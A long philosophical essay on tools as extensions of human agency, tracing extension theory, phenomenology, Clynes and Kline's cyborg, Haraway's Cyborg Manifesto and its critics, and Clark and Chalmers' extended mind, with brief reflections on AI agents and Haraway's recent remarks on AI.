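# Tools as extensions of human agency, and when a tool becomes independent of its users: from Haraway's cyborg to AI agents

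## What does it mean to call a tool an extension of its user?

The idea that tools extend the people who use them is common in both the philosophy of technology and everyday thinking. A hammer adds weight to the arm, for example, and a diary preserves what its writer would forget. In the widest sense, a tool is anything a person uses as a means to an end, whether it was designed for that purpose or merely picked up, like a stick in the woods. To call a tool an extension is to claim that it is not only useful but works as part of its user's body, mind or action, rather than as a separate thing the user has to deal with. This claim usually comes with a view of agency, the capacity to act for goals or reasons, in which people supply the goals and the tool helps them achieve more than they could with bare hands.

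In 1960 two researchers coined the word "cyborg" for a hybrid of organism and machine, and Donna Haraway later made the cyborg a political image. People now use tools that finish their sentences and carry out tasks unsupervised. Whether such tools still extend their users depends largely on what "extension" means.

### Body, mind and intention

Writers mean different things when they call a tool an extension of its user. Steinert (2016), in *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology*, identifies four positions, on which technology extends the organism, the lived body and its senses, human intentions, or human faculties. Three claims cover most of what writers mean. A tool may extend the body, as a ladder adds to the reach of an arm. It may extend the mind, as a calculator adds to what someone can work out. Or it may extend the reach of a person's intentions, as a mousetrap does when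 it catches a mouse while its owner sleeps, even though it doesn't resemble a human organ or do anyone's thinking.

The German geographer Ernst Kapp first stated the bodily claim in full in 1877, in a book that *Operations of Culture* (Kirkwood and Weatherby, 2018) calls arguably the first philosophy of technology. He held that people unconsciously project the form and function of their organs into the things they make, and notice the likeness only afterwards. *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (Brey, 2000) lists Kapp's examples: the bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand a bowl, and the nerves telegraph cables. A machine's likeness to the body doesn't show that the body is a machine. *En el principio era la mano* (Esposito, 2019) compares the machine to a portrait of Louis XVI, which resembles the king without giving anyone grounds to conclude that the king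 is a portrait.

Brey's counterexamples to Kapp are hard to answer. Fishing nets, books, lighters and aeroplanes have no obvious model in the human body. Comparing a net to webbed fingers is weak support for Kapp, because any two things are alike in some respect.

For Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, a tool only had to resemble a human faculty in function to count as an extension of it, and he applied the idea to the mind as well as the body. Clothing extends the skin's control of heat, and the wheel extends the feet. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he wrote that electric media extend the central nervous system, and he expected a last phase in which machines would simulate consciousness. This version has counterexamples too. Brey observes that electric lighting produces light, which no human faculty does.

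The claim that tools extend intentions comes from the philosopher David Rothenberg, who wrote in the 1990s that people thrust their intentions on the world when they make things. Brey doubts that a tool can extend an intention, and proposes that tools instead extend the set of means by which people realize their intentions. At first, those means are only people's own bodily and mental faculties. For example, someone under an unclimbable tree cannot reach an apple ten feet overhead, but could get it with a stick, a ladder or a chainsaw. This account also covers electric light, since a new means need not resemble an old one.

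Under the repaired definition, any added means is an extension, so nearly everything a person uses is one, and Brey accepts that animals and other people qualify. He imagines a landlord who cannot calculate how many pounds of rice to plant and hires an expert to do it. The expert extends the landlord's mental abilities, and the planters he hires next extend his physical ones. But the expert has her own aims and can resign, and nobody would call her part of the landlord in the way his hand is. We therefore cannot use Brey's definition to decide whether a tool works as part of its user or as a separate helper, which is the question in dispute with AI systems.

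The same essay also contains a narrower notion of extension, in which the tool and the organ form one functional unit. A telescope enhances sight by working together with the eye, whereas an infrared detector works without it. Similarly, a megaphone needs a human voice to amplify, whereas a speech synthesizer replaces the voice.

### The tool that goes unnoticed

Phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the standpoint of the person who has it, approaches extension by describing what it is like to use a tool. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger argued that people come to know a hammer as a hammer by using it, not by staring at it. He wrote that a tool in proper use has to "withdraw", and the worker is then concerned with the shoe being made rather than the needle. Transparency is the usual name for this state, in which a user attends to the task through the tool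 without noticing the tool.

A tool stops being transparent to its user when something goes wrong. Heidegger wrote that a damaged tool becomes conspicuous, and that the user discovers the damage by trying to work with it, before inspecting its properties. He also described the missing tool, whose absence makes everything else on the bench obtrusive, and the thing that stands in the way. Even then, the user does not encounter a bare object. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, a driver with a puncture experiences it as an interruption to her driving, rather than seeing the tire as a lump of rubber with a certain mass.

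It is slightly too simple to say that people notice tools only when they fail. The encyclopedia entry reports the philosophers Cappuccio and Wheeler's worry that wholly transparent use is an ideal that skilled people rarely if ever reach, because activity is seldom perfectly smooth and people always keep some awareness of their own moving bodies. Transparency is better treated as a matter of degree. It also isn't enough to make a tool an extension of its user, since a household can forget its boiler for months without the boiler becoming part of anyone.

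The most famous example in this literature is the blind man's cane, described by the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He wrote that for a practised user, the cane is no longer an object. Its tip has become a sensitive zone that extends the range of touch, and the user does not work out where things are from the cane's length. Merleau-Ponty compared this to a woman who keeps the feather in her hat clear of doorways without calculating, and to a driver who sees that the car will fit through a gap. In each case, habit has made the object part of the person's sense of their own body's size and reach.

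The cane also illustrates coupling, which is continuous two-way influence between a person and a tool. The hand sweeps the cane, the cane strikes a kerb, the jolt alters the next sweep, and this continues as long as the person walks. Hammering also involves coupling, but the two tools serve different purposes. Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, classes both cases as "embodiment". Brey (2000) objects that people perceive their surroundings through a cane, a telescope or a dentist's probe, but do not use a hammer to perceive.

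A more serious objection is that the description rests on a sighted man's simulation of blindness, as Reynolds argues in *Merleau-Ponty, World-Creating Blindness, and the Phenomenology of Non-Normate Bodies*. Merleau-Ponty remarks that anyone who wants to get used to a cane can try it on a few objects and will have it in hand after some time. Reynolds doubts that this gives a sighted person what a blind person has. The sighted person annexes the cane, adding it to a body that stays organized around sight, whereas a blind person may incorporate it into a different way of perceiving. Reynolds cites John Hull, who lost his sight late and came to describe blindness as a condition of the whole body that creates a world of its own.

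Reynolds also points out that the phenomenologists left out other people. A stranger sees the white cane and starts to shout, as if its user were deaf. A shopkeeper refuses service, or a crossing has no audible signal. The cane then becomes conspicuous although nothing is wrong with it. The claim that practised users feel the pavement and not the stick can still stand, but this transparency depends on streets and bystanders as well as on the tool and the user's skill. A philosopher who tries a stick for an afternoon gets poor evidence about both the surroundings and skilled use.

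### Numbness

McLuhan was alarmed by tools that go unnoticed. *The Gadget Lover*, his chapter on the myth of Narcissus, insists that Narcissus mistook his reflection for another person rather than falling in love with himself. This extension of himself numbed him until he became its "servomechanism", a device that follows the signals of whatever controls it. McLuhan thought every technology did something similar. As trade speeds up and loads grow heavier, for example, the wheel takes over the work of the feet. That work then happens outside the body at a new intensity, which the nervous system can bear only by dulling perception of it. McLuhan called this process self-amputation and concluded that people come to serve their extensions, as the cowboy serves his horse and the executive his clock.

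The physiology behind McLuhan's claim is weak. He borrowed it from the medical researchers Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas, who studied disease and stress, and he conceded that neither had set out to explain technology. His underlying observation does not depend on it. If users do not notice a tool while it works, they will find it hard to notice what it is doing to them, or for whom. Brey quotes McLuhan's question "Who owns your extended eyes?" and adds his own example of a seat belt, which protects the driver from injury and the insurer from loss. One object can extend several people at once, and their interests may differ. Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human*, raises the same difficulty for whole societies when he asks whether technology is a strategy of humanity towards nature or of some humans over others.

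### The first cyborg

The word "cyborg" comes from an article about space travel, Clynes and Kline's *Cyborgs and Space* (1960). They thought it a mistake to send people into space inside a bubble of earthly air, which they compared to a fish taking a little water along to live on land. They preferred to change how the body regulates itself. Bodies already keep temperature, blood pressure and much else steady without conscious effort, which physiologists call homeostasis. By their definition, a cyborg incorporates outside components that extend this unconscious self-regulation so that the organism can live in a new environment.

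Clynes and Kline's most concrete proposal built on an existing device, an osmotic pump small enough to implant under a rat's skin, which could release as little as 0.01 millilitres of a drug a day for 200 days. They wanted to connect such a pump to a sensor and a controller. The sensor would measure systolic blood pressure, and the controller would compare the reading with a reference value suited to conditions in space, then use the difference to control the release of a drug that raises or lowers the pressure. The next reading would reflect the dose, and the loop would repeat. They admitted that nobody could build this without first knowing what blood pressure is best in space. Other proposals in the article, such as a fuel cell to replace breathing, were openly speculative.

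"Cyborgs and Space" says that an astronaut who must keep checking instruments and making adjustments merely to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine". The cyborg's devices would do this work automatically, leaving the person free to explore, create, think and feel. So the first cyborg already contained a machine that acted by itself, and its designers saw this as the whole benefit. Unlike a cane, which does nothing until a hand moves it, the pump works without its wearer's attention. This makes it more intimate than the cane, yet less dependent on what its wearer does from moment to moment. But the pump has no goals of its own, since people choose the reference value it maintains and it cannot change that value.

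Clynes and Kline thought an astronaut might become psychotic on a long voyage and refuse medication, denying that anything was wrong. They therefore recommended that a crewmate or controllers on Earth be able to trigger a device inside the astronaut's body to release the drug. The device would then carry out someone else's intention against the astronaut's own. It would extend the reach of whoever triggered it, and it is hard to see how it would still extend the astronaut's.

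### Five tools

Two kinds of computer program have made these old puzzles practical. A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and produces language in reply to a prompt, which is whatever the user types or says. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well, and further training steers it towards useful replies. The model answers a prompt by generating one fragment at a time, adding each to the text before generating the next. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a given goal without step-by-step instruction. Many agents are built around a language model. The model generates a command, such as one to search the web or edit a file. Other software runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to generate the next command.

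Five tools illustrate the range from Merleau-Ponty's white cane to these systems. The cane moves when its user moves it. A notebook keeps what its owner wrote unchanged, and one such notebook, belonging to a fictional man named Otto, became the standard case in the debate over whether a mind can extend beyond the head. Unlike the cane and the notebook, a navigation app works out a route, and works out another when the driver misses a turn, though the driver still steers. A writing assistant that completes sentences suggests words before the writer has chosen any, and the writer accepts them, changes them or keeps typing. Finally, a software agent can be given a goal, such as arranging a trip to Lisbon for under 600 euros. It compares flights, fills in forms and perhaps pays while the person who asked for the trip does something else.

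In Brey's broad sense all five are extensions, since each adds to what its user can get done. In the stricter sense, where the tool works as part of the person, the cane is the strongest candidate and the software agent looks more like the landlord's hired expert. It is hard to say at which of these steps, and why, the tool stops being the user's own. The order of the list does not settle this, because a tool can be close to its user and still independent in some respect. Clynes and Kline's pump acts unaided from inside the body, while the notebook lies on a desk and does nothing. Independence, or autonomy, also comes in several kinds.

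## What did Haraway mean by saying that we are cyborgs?

Clynes and Kline's cyborg was an astronaut with a pump under the skin. Twenty-five years later Donna Haraway, who had trained as a biologist and taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied the word to everybody in a 1985 essay for the journal *Socialist Review*. Most people now read a later version, *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1991). The journal had asked her and several other writers for five pages on what socialist feminists should do after Ronald Reagan's election, as she recalled in Gane's interview *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (2006). Her feminist friends at the time thought the cyborg was all bad, but she thought they should take up this despised figure rather than retreat to an imagined state of nature.

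Haraway defined the cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism, and as "a creature of social reality as well as a creature of fiction". Much of the essay's difficulty comes from her refusal to choose between reality and fiction.

### Three boundaries

Haraway began with three distinctions that she thought had broken down in the United States by the late twentieth century. One was the distinction between humans and animals. People had looked for human uniqueness in language, tool use, social behaviour and mental events, but she thought none of these settled whether humans are separate from animals. She added that many people no longer felt any need to separate the two.

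The line between organisms and machines had blurred. Machines had acquired features once thought unique to living things, and biologists had begun to describe living things much as engineers describe machines. Geneticists wrote of codes and read-outs, and immunologists described a system that recognizes self and other. Engineers used the same vocabulary of information and feedback for telephone networks and weapons.

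Haraway treated the line between the physical and the non-physical as a special case of this. A microelectronic device consists largely of signals, so it is hard to see and easy to carry. She warned that small machines could be more dangerous because they are small, as cruise missiles are, and that their lightness hid a great deal of human pain in places like Detroit and Singapore. She later liked this part of the essay least. She told Gane that anyone who thinks the virtual is immaterial forgets the mines, factories and migrant workers behind it.

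Haraway concluded from these breakdowns that "we are all chimeras" and, "in short, we are cyborgs". The 2016 reprint of *A Cyborg Manifesto* shortens this to "in short, cyborgs" without changing the claim. In 2006 she said the claim was "not about having an implant" but about what people "have been made to become" in a world that treats them as information systems. She meant this as a statement about what exists, though she added that people also live in other ways.

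Haraway was also making a claim about a particular historical period. She was willing to date the cyborg from the late nineteenth century, the 1930s or the Second World War, but not to apply the term to all of human history, as the philosopher Andy Clark later did when he called people natural-born cyborgs. On her account, someone with a walking stick in 1700 had extended her reach but was not a cyborg. An office worker whose employer monitors and schedules her by computer may be one, even with no device attached to her.

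Describing machines and organisms in the same terms doesn't make them the same kind of thing. Similar feedback equations can describe a thermostat and the body's control of its temperature, for example, but the body is still not a heating system. Haraway partly guarded against this objection by writing that no fundamental separation remained "in our formal knowledge" of machine and organism, which is a claim about the sciences. But she also thought that such descriptions have effects. Planners who describe childbearing in terms of rates, costs and constraints are likely to devise policies that treat women as components with adjustable output. The description then helps to produce the situation it describes, and that situation makes people cyborgs in her sense more than any discovery about bodies and machines does.

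### A myth for socialist feminism

Haraway called her cyborg an "ironic political myth". She used irony to mean holding incompatible things together because both are necessary and true. The cyborg was, in her words, the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism, and she cited the $84 billion for command, control, communications and intelligence in the 1984 US defence budget. But she added that illegitimate offspring are often unfaithful to their origins. A cyborg world might mean a final grid of control over the planet, but it might also mean a life in which people don't fear their kinship with animals and machines. She wanted readers to look from both perspectives at once, because each reveals dangers and possibilities that can't be seen from the other.

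Haraway used the cyborg myth in a dispute among feminists about what unites women. Marxist and socialist feminists had answered that it was labour, which they expanded to include housework and mothering. For the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, it was men's sexual appropriation of women. Haraway objected that each theory made one kind of experience stand for every woman's, and that white feminists of both schools had kept an embarrassed silence about race. She preferred the theorist Chela Sandoval's account of "women of colour" as a group formed by conscious alliance, whose members share no essential trait. Haraway described this kind of unity as based on affinity rather than identity.

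A cyborg suits coalition politics because it has no lost natural whole to return to. Haraway's example of a cyborg society was the Livermore Action Group, a Californian campaign against nuclear weapons work that united witches, engineers, elders, Christians and Leninists. So "we are cyborgs" is partly an invitation to this politics, though one can accept the description without joining in. Haraway was also uneasy about the word "we", and asked in the essay who counted as "us" in her own rhetoric.

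Haraway used the term "informatics of domination" for the networks of power that she saw replacing older industrial hierarchies. Her two-column chart shows reproduction giving way to replication, labour to robotics and mind to artificial intelligence. In these networks, those in control care less about the integrity of a person or thing than about interfaces and rates of flow. They can take any component apart and connect it to any other if both use a common code.

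Her main economic example was the "homework economy", a term she took from Richard Gordon. Employers were making all kinds of work resemble jobs that only women used to do, with little security and hours that ignored any limit on the working day. Electronics firms, for example, recruited young Korean women straight from high school. Haraway insisted that new technologies made this economy possible but did not cause it. She called her subject the social relations of science and technology, and she cited Langdon Winner's argument that artefacts have politics.

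Haraway's definition of a cyborg covers more than a person using a tool. An engineer in California and an assembly worker in Korea might both belong to the system that produces and runs a computer. The computer extends what the engineer can do, and extends what her employer can do even more, while the assembly worker supplies eyes and fingers to a process that others direct. Both are cyborgs by Haraway's definition, so calling someone a cyborg doesn't show who is using whom. Some readers thought Haraway was advocating universal coding when she described it, but she told Gane that she had been "inhabiting a nightmare descriptively".

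### Lively machines

Haraway's statements about machines themselves are harder to reconcile. She wrote that before cybernetics, the mid-century science of feedback and control, machines were not "self-moving, self-designing, autonomous". They could only caricature man's dream of being his own author, and it was paranoid to think otherwise. "Now we are not so sure," she added, and a few lines later she called our machines "disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert". Yet near the end of the essay she wrote, "The machine is us, our processes, an aspect of our embodiment." She said that we can be responsible for machines and that they "do not dominate or threaten us".

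If machines may now be autonomous, it is unclear how Haraway could be so sure that they threaten nobody, especially since she had called some of them deadly. The context removes some of this tension. When Gane asked whether "disturbingly lively" was a provocation or a serious remark about machines whose agency rivals that of humans, Haraway said it was both. It was also a complaint about her political friends, who she thought were stuck in criticism of technology. The later passage belongs to a list of what follows from taking cyborgs seriously "as other than our enemies", and it recommends an attitude to machines rather than predicting what they will do.

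Besides, something can be lively and still be part of a person. A person's heartbeat is part of her even though she doesn't control it, and Clynes and Kline wanted their pump to work unattended in the same way. Haraway still took the liveliness of machines seriously. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each dealt a blow to human self-importance, and she added a fourth, that people must acknowledge that "our machines are lively too".

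The passages can be reconciled by reading Haraway as rejecting the whole contest between master and tool. People who fear that machines will master them and people who hope to master machines both assume that the two are separate and that one must control the other. Haraway emphasized responsibility for boundaries instead: "We are responsible for boundaries; we are they." Someone decides where a person ends and a device begins, and others live with the result. If a clinic can change an implant's settings without asking the patient, for example, the question is who arranged this and for whose benefit.

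Haraway's later remarks fit this reading. In a 2003 interview, Electronic Book Review's *Prospects for a Materialist Informatics*, she objected to "pseudo-universalist categories like man and machine" and preferred to ask about a system's designers, makers, users and marketers, and where each stands in it. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti reads her similarly in *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2006), contrasting her with the sociologist Bruno Latour because Haraway keeps the subject's ethical and political accountability in view.

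Haraway supports this claim philosophically by attacking dualisms. She argued that Western traditions have used pairs such as mind/body, maker/made and agent/resource to justify the domination of women, people of colour, workers, animals and nature. In each pair, one member is treated as the independent self and the other as existing to serve it. But the master knows that he is master only because the servant serves him, so his independence is an illusion. High technology makes the illusion harder to maintain, because it is no longer clear "who makes and who is made". For example, a programmer might write software and, after using it for ten years, plan her work in the units it provides.

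The argument complicates the question of when a tool becomes independent of its users, because it implies that the users were never independent either. This is a good objection to absolute autonomy, which no person or machine has, but it is less useful against autonomy that comes in kinds and degrees. For example, Brey's landlord depends on the expert he hires, and she depends on the wages he pays, but each can still want something the other doesn't.

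Haraway treated "self-moving", "self-designing" and "autonomous" as one property, but they are different, and none of them clearly implies having aims. A washing machine, for example, runs through its cycle unaided but doesn't design anything. In 1985 she had little need to be precise about this, because officers chose the targets of the missiles she feared, so it was reasonable to see people and institutions as the threat. But if a machine pursued an aim that neither its users nor its makers had chosen, the aim would not be theirs, even though they might well be responsible for having built the machine. The Manifesto doesn't explain what to do in that case, and redrawing the boundary of "us" to include the machine would not change what it was pursuing.

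I see no need to treat these as rival interpretations

Haraway gave good reasons for asking who built and who runs a machine before calling it an enemy, but none for thinking that a machine could never become one.

### Writing

Haraway called an old technology, writing, "pre-eminently the technology of cyborgs." She had in mind groups such as Black Americans, who had risked death to learn and to teach reading, and colonized peoples, who had long been told that their lack of writing made them primitive. For such groups, writing meant "seizing the tools to mark the world that marked them as other."

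Haraway's fullest example is the Chicana poet Cherríe Moraga, who takes up the story of Malinche, the Indigenous woman who mastered the language of the conqueror Cortés and became his mistress. Moraga writes in a mix of English and Spanish, both conquerors' languages, and has no original language to return to. She becomes the writer she is by working in these languages, so her writing does more than extend a self that was already complete.

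Haraway linked writing with newer technologies because she thought both work by inscription. She described the silicon chip as a surface for writing, and biotechnology as a writing technology. A military command system needs a code that every part reads the same way. She saw cyborg politics as a struggle against such "perfect communication", one that makes room for noise, mixture and double meanings.

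*Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, puts stories at the centre of the Manifesto. It argues that they were the tools Haraway wanted feminists to seize, and that people who search her work for advice about gadgets take her too literally. It also argues that the "confusion of boundaries" she celebrated has lost its force now that academic reviewers struggle to tell machine prose from human prose. AI products, it adds, hide the labour of contractors, some of whom earn two dollars an hour labelling data. This is close to what Haraway wrote about invisible machines and the homework economy.

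The essay is less convincing when it says that machine learning is antithetical to new stories because machine learning draws on historical data. Moraga also drew on inherited material, and she made something new from it. If her splicing differs from a language model's, it must be for another reason, perhaps because of what she had at stake.

### People who use prostheses

The Manifesto gives very little space to the people most literally joined to machines. Haraway wrote that "paraplegics and other severely handicapped people" can perhaps have the most intense experiences of hybridization with communication devices. She then turned to *The Ship Who Sang*, Anne McCaffrey's 1969 novel about a severely disabled child whose brain becomes part of a complex machine. Haraway listed gender, sexuality, embodiment and skill as things reconstituted in the story, but did not include disability.

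The disability scholar Alison Kafer took up the omission in *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013). She objects that writers on the cyborg, including Haraway, treat disabled people as self-evident examples and give little attention to their politics or to practical matters such as what a device costs and who can get one. In her essay *Common Cyborg* (2018), the poet Jillian Weise, who wears a computerized prosthetic leg, more bluntly accuses Haraway of taking over the cyborg's identity and leaving out the disabled people on whom the idea depends. Weise calls nondisabled people who claim to be cyborgs because of their gadgets "tryborgs".

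Weise's charge is slightly too strong as a description of the text. Disabled people do appear in the Manifesto, and Haraway remarks in an endnote that publicity about aids for them makes military technology look benign. But her sentence about paraplegics is a guess about other people's experience, and her argument doesn't need it. Haraway said in 2006 that the cyborg was not about implants. Defending her on the grounds that she never meant prostheses in particular would make the problem worse, because it suggests that she mentioned paraplegics for effect.

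Kafer's own response is more generous. She keeps the cyborg and thinks disability activists can use its emphasis on coalition and impurity, as long as they also attend to the lives of actual disabled people. Kafer is holding Haraway to her own rule that no group's experience should stand in for another's. Those lives also show something the metaphor obscures, which is that people may not control the technology attached to their bodies. A prosthetic leg with a processor is closer to its wearer than a phone is to its owner, but the manufacturer may control the software and an insurer may refuse to pay for a replacement.

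### Dogs and other partners

Haraway came to find the cyborg too narrow. In *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), she wrote mainly about dogs and described cyborgs as "junior siblings" in a much larger family of companion species. She told Gane that she had stopped using the word "posthuman" because enthusiasts for technological enhancement had appropriated it so easily. She had no patience with plans to download human consciousness onto a chip. She called herself "a compostist, not a posthumanist" in an interview with The Brooklyn Rail (2017).

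Training with her dog Cayenne became Haraway's standard example. The two learn to focus on each other within the arbitrary rules of a game, and end up doing something new that neither can do alone. Merleau-Ponty's cane also gives its user new abilities, but a cane has no point of view. Haraway wanted to know how the dog interpreted her. She credited the French philosopher Jacques Derrida with noticing, when he stood naked in front of his cat, that the animal was responding to him and not merely reacting. But she faulted him for not being curious about what mattered to the cat.

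This work offers a model, missing from the Manifesto, for living with a partner that has its own aims. A handler is responsible for her dog, although it isn't part of her and she doesn't fully control it. It is much less clear that any machine is a partner of this kind. Haraway included cyborgs in the family of companion species, but she offered no test for whether a machine is responding or only reacting. With dogs, she could rely on biology and years of daily contact.

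The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles has come closer to offering one. Her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) criticizes the belief that information can exist without a body. She argued that people who hold this belief come to see the body as the original prosthesis, the first tool that each person learns to operate. Adding more tools would then continue the same process, and nothing would mark where the person ends. Hayles objected that bodies matter. In a passage that Gane read to Haraway, Hayles allowed that humans might enter into symbiosis with intelligent machines or be displaced by them. But she saw "a limit to how seamlessly" the two could join, because they are embodied differently. Haraway said she mostly agreed, so "the machine is us" cannot have meant that humans and machines join seamlessly.

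In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles defined cognition as a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning. Cognition in this sense doesn't require consciousness. Plants, bacteria and some technical systems are capable of it, but a landslide isn't. *Bacteria to AI* (2025) extends the idea by treating AI systems as possible symbionts of human beings. Hayles's definition separates lively things from inert ones more clearly than Haraway did, but even a system that adjusts traffic lights to congestion can meet it while serving only the purposes of the city that installed it.

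### Slow AI

Haraway has commented on present AI several times since 2025, usually briefly. In her 2025 Erasmus Prize speech (Praemium Erasmianum Foundation, *Acceptance Speech*), she said that energy-guzzling AI data centres "remember and think for us (which us?)" at unfathomable cost. She had asked the same question about her own rhetoric forty years earlier. She still affirmed "liberatory cyborg practices" and praised technically skilled activists who recover censored data on climate, health and biodiversity.

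In Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), the broadcaster Flanders asked Haraway what a new manifesto would contain. Haraway answered that it would have to deal with "the Open AI world". She would also write about "monocultures of the mind", meaning the flattening of thought into something merely instrumental, and about algorithms that "give us this world rather than the world we need".

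She was more concrete in a 2026 interview with El País, reported in HuffPost's *Donna Haraway, filósofa*. She said that AI is not the devil but a set of tools that has attracted far too much capital, not for the best ends, and that does enormous environmental damage. She gets AI summaries whenever she uses Google, whether she wants them or not, and said she was too lazy to learn to use AI deliberately. She favours a "slow AI", developed only as far as sustainable energy, sustainable ecology and a creative reorganization of work allow.

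These remarks are about capital, energy, labour and habits of thought, as expected given that Haraway puts responsibility for boundaries first. None of them concerns a machine with aims of its own. Haraway had denied that the machine was an "it", so "a set of tools" is a surprisingly conventional description, and it does not fill the gap in the Manifesto.

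## When does a tool count as part of the mind?

Haraway thought that people draw the boundary between a person and a device, and that they are responsible for where they draw it. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked where the mind's boundary lies, and argued that things outside the body can literally be part of a person's mental states or processes. According to a footnote, they listed their names in order of how strongly they believed this.

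### Turning shapes on a screen

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument with three people who have to judge whether a shape on a computer screen would fit a socket. The first rotates the shape in her imagination. The second can press a button that rotates it on the screen. The third, who lives in the future, has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. Most people would accept that the implant does part of its owner's thinking. But the button does the same job, and the obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers replied that this difference can't settle whether the button is part of the mind, because the dispute is about whether the mind stops at the skull.

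Players of the computer game Tetris press a button to turn falling shapes so that they fit into gaps below. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, whereas turning it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits. They called this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. Plugging a hole in a dam is different, because the physical change is itself the goal.

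Clark and Chalmers generalized from such cases to what philosophers now call the parity principle. They said that if a part of the world does something we would readily count as part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. The player and the screen form a coupled system, and removing the screen would reduce what the player can do, much as removing part of her brain would.

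Wheeler explains in *Breaking the Waves* that to apply the parity principle, we start with the person and the tool, imagine something inside the head doing exactly what the tool does, and ask whether we would call that mental. Critics have sometimes reversed the comparison and taken the principle to require that a tool work the way a brain does. An examiner who marks scripts without seeing the names follows a similar rule, but also needs a standard for good answers. Likewise, applying the parity principle requires a standard for what is mental, which the principle doesn't supply.

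### Otto's notebook

To argue that beliefs, as well as processing, can extend beyond the head, Clark and Chalmers described two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

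Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, just as people believe thousands of things they aren't thinking about. Clark and Chalmers claimed that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions as memory guides Inga's. They rejected the alternative, that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, because it would add a clause about the notebook to every explanation of what he does. They thought this as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

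They added a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. Earlier philosophers, notably Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, had argued that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. In their examples, though, the twins behave identically. Otto and his twin end up on different streets, so here the outside factor partly determines where each man goes.

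Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He endorses what he reads automatically.
- He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about their last criterion, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, since people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing. Clark's later list, usually called the "trust and glue" criteria, keeps only availability, access and trust.

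Otto's notebook can count as part of his memory even though he can lose it, because Inga can also lose access to her memories when she is drunk. It can also count even though he has to use his eyes to retrieve the address. The robot in the *Terminator* films sees its stored memories displayed in its visual field, and they still seem to be its memories. The trust condition needs more care, because people do check their memories, often without noticing. Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, quotes Clark's answer that notebook entries may go through the same automatic checks as memories. Clark excludes deliberate scrutiny, of the kind people give to other people's opinions.

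Otto also seems too well organized for someone with Alzheimer's disease. A real person with the disease may forget to write things down, or forget that he owns a notebook, and would then fail the first condition. This doesn't damage the argument, which needs only one possible case, but it makes the example weak evidence about how often minds extend into tools.

### Born to take in tools

Clark thought minds extend beyond the body all the time. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), as quoted in First Things' review, he wrote that human minds had not been confined to the "biological skinbag" since people first spoke. He had made the case earlier in the essay *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (2000), where he said he had no implants and didn't even wear glasses, but called it the "plain and literal truth" that he was becoming a cyborg.

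His reason was his view that brains work by completing patterns, as when someone hears the first bars of a song and recalls the rest. That suits them to recognizing faces and catching a Frisbee, but not to long chains of logic. Most people can't multiply 667 by 999 in their heads, but they can do it on paper by working through small steps they already know, such as 9 times 7, and writing down each result.

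Clark also needed to explain why other animals don't do this. He suggested that the human cortex is unusually plastic and that a long childhood lets it develop around the words and tools a child encounters. He cited the neuroscientists Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, who thought that experience helps build new neural circuits as well as adjust old ones. Clark admitted that the question was largely unresolved. Even if he was right about plasticity, his literal claim would need more support, because the brain could grow to suit a tool, as a child's foot grows to suit her shoes, without the tool becoming part of the mind.

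Haraway used the cyborg to ask who gains from joining people to machines and what politics might follow, whereas Clark used it to explain why human beings reason as they do. People have therefore been cyborgs in his sense for as long as they have had speech, and being one need not put them at odds with their employers.

### Tools that are unlike brains

Paper is useful for long multiplication because, unlike a brain, it keeps a figure unchanged for as long as anyone needs it. This difference suggests another argument for extension, which Wheeler traces to an exchange in 1998. The philosopher Gerard O'Brien had objected that a notebook stores separate sentences, whereas the brain probably stores information in networks that generalize and degrade gradually when damaged. Clark replied that such differences make tools worth having, and that the brain supplies whatever the world doesn't.

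John Sutton and Richard Menary developed this idea, known as complementarity. Sutton argued that the inner and outer parts of a cognitive system can have quite different properties, as long as they jointly contribute to flexible thought and action. Menary emphasized the skilled handling of symbols. For example, a child studying algebra learns rules for moving terms around on a page, and can then solve problems she couldn't solve without the page.

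Wheeler accepts these facts but denies that they prove extension. If the notation differs so much from what the brain does, he argues, we can just as well say that the thinking happens in the brain and the notation supports it. He concludes that defenders of the extended mind need a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive that doesn't mention where it happens. His example is an old theory that some kinds of reasoning consist of combining symbols according to rules. Under that theory, a brain and the symbols it works with on paper might together count as one reasoning system. Wheeler doesn't claim that the theory is true, so he describes the kind of argument that would succeed but doesn't yet provide one.

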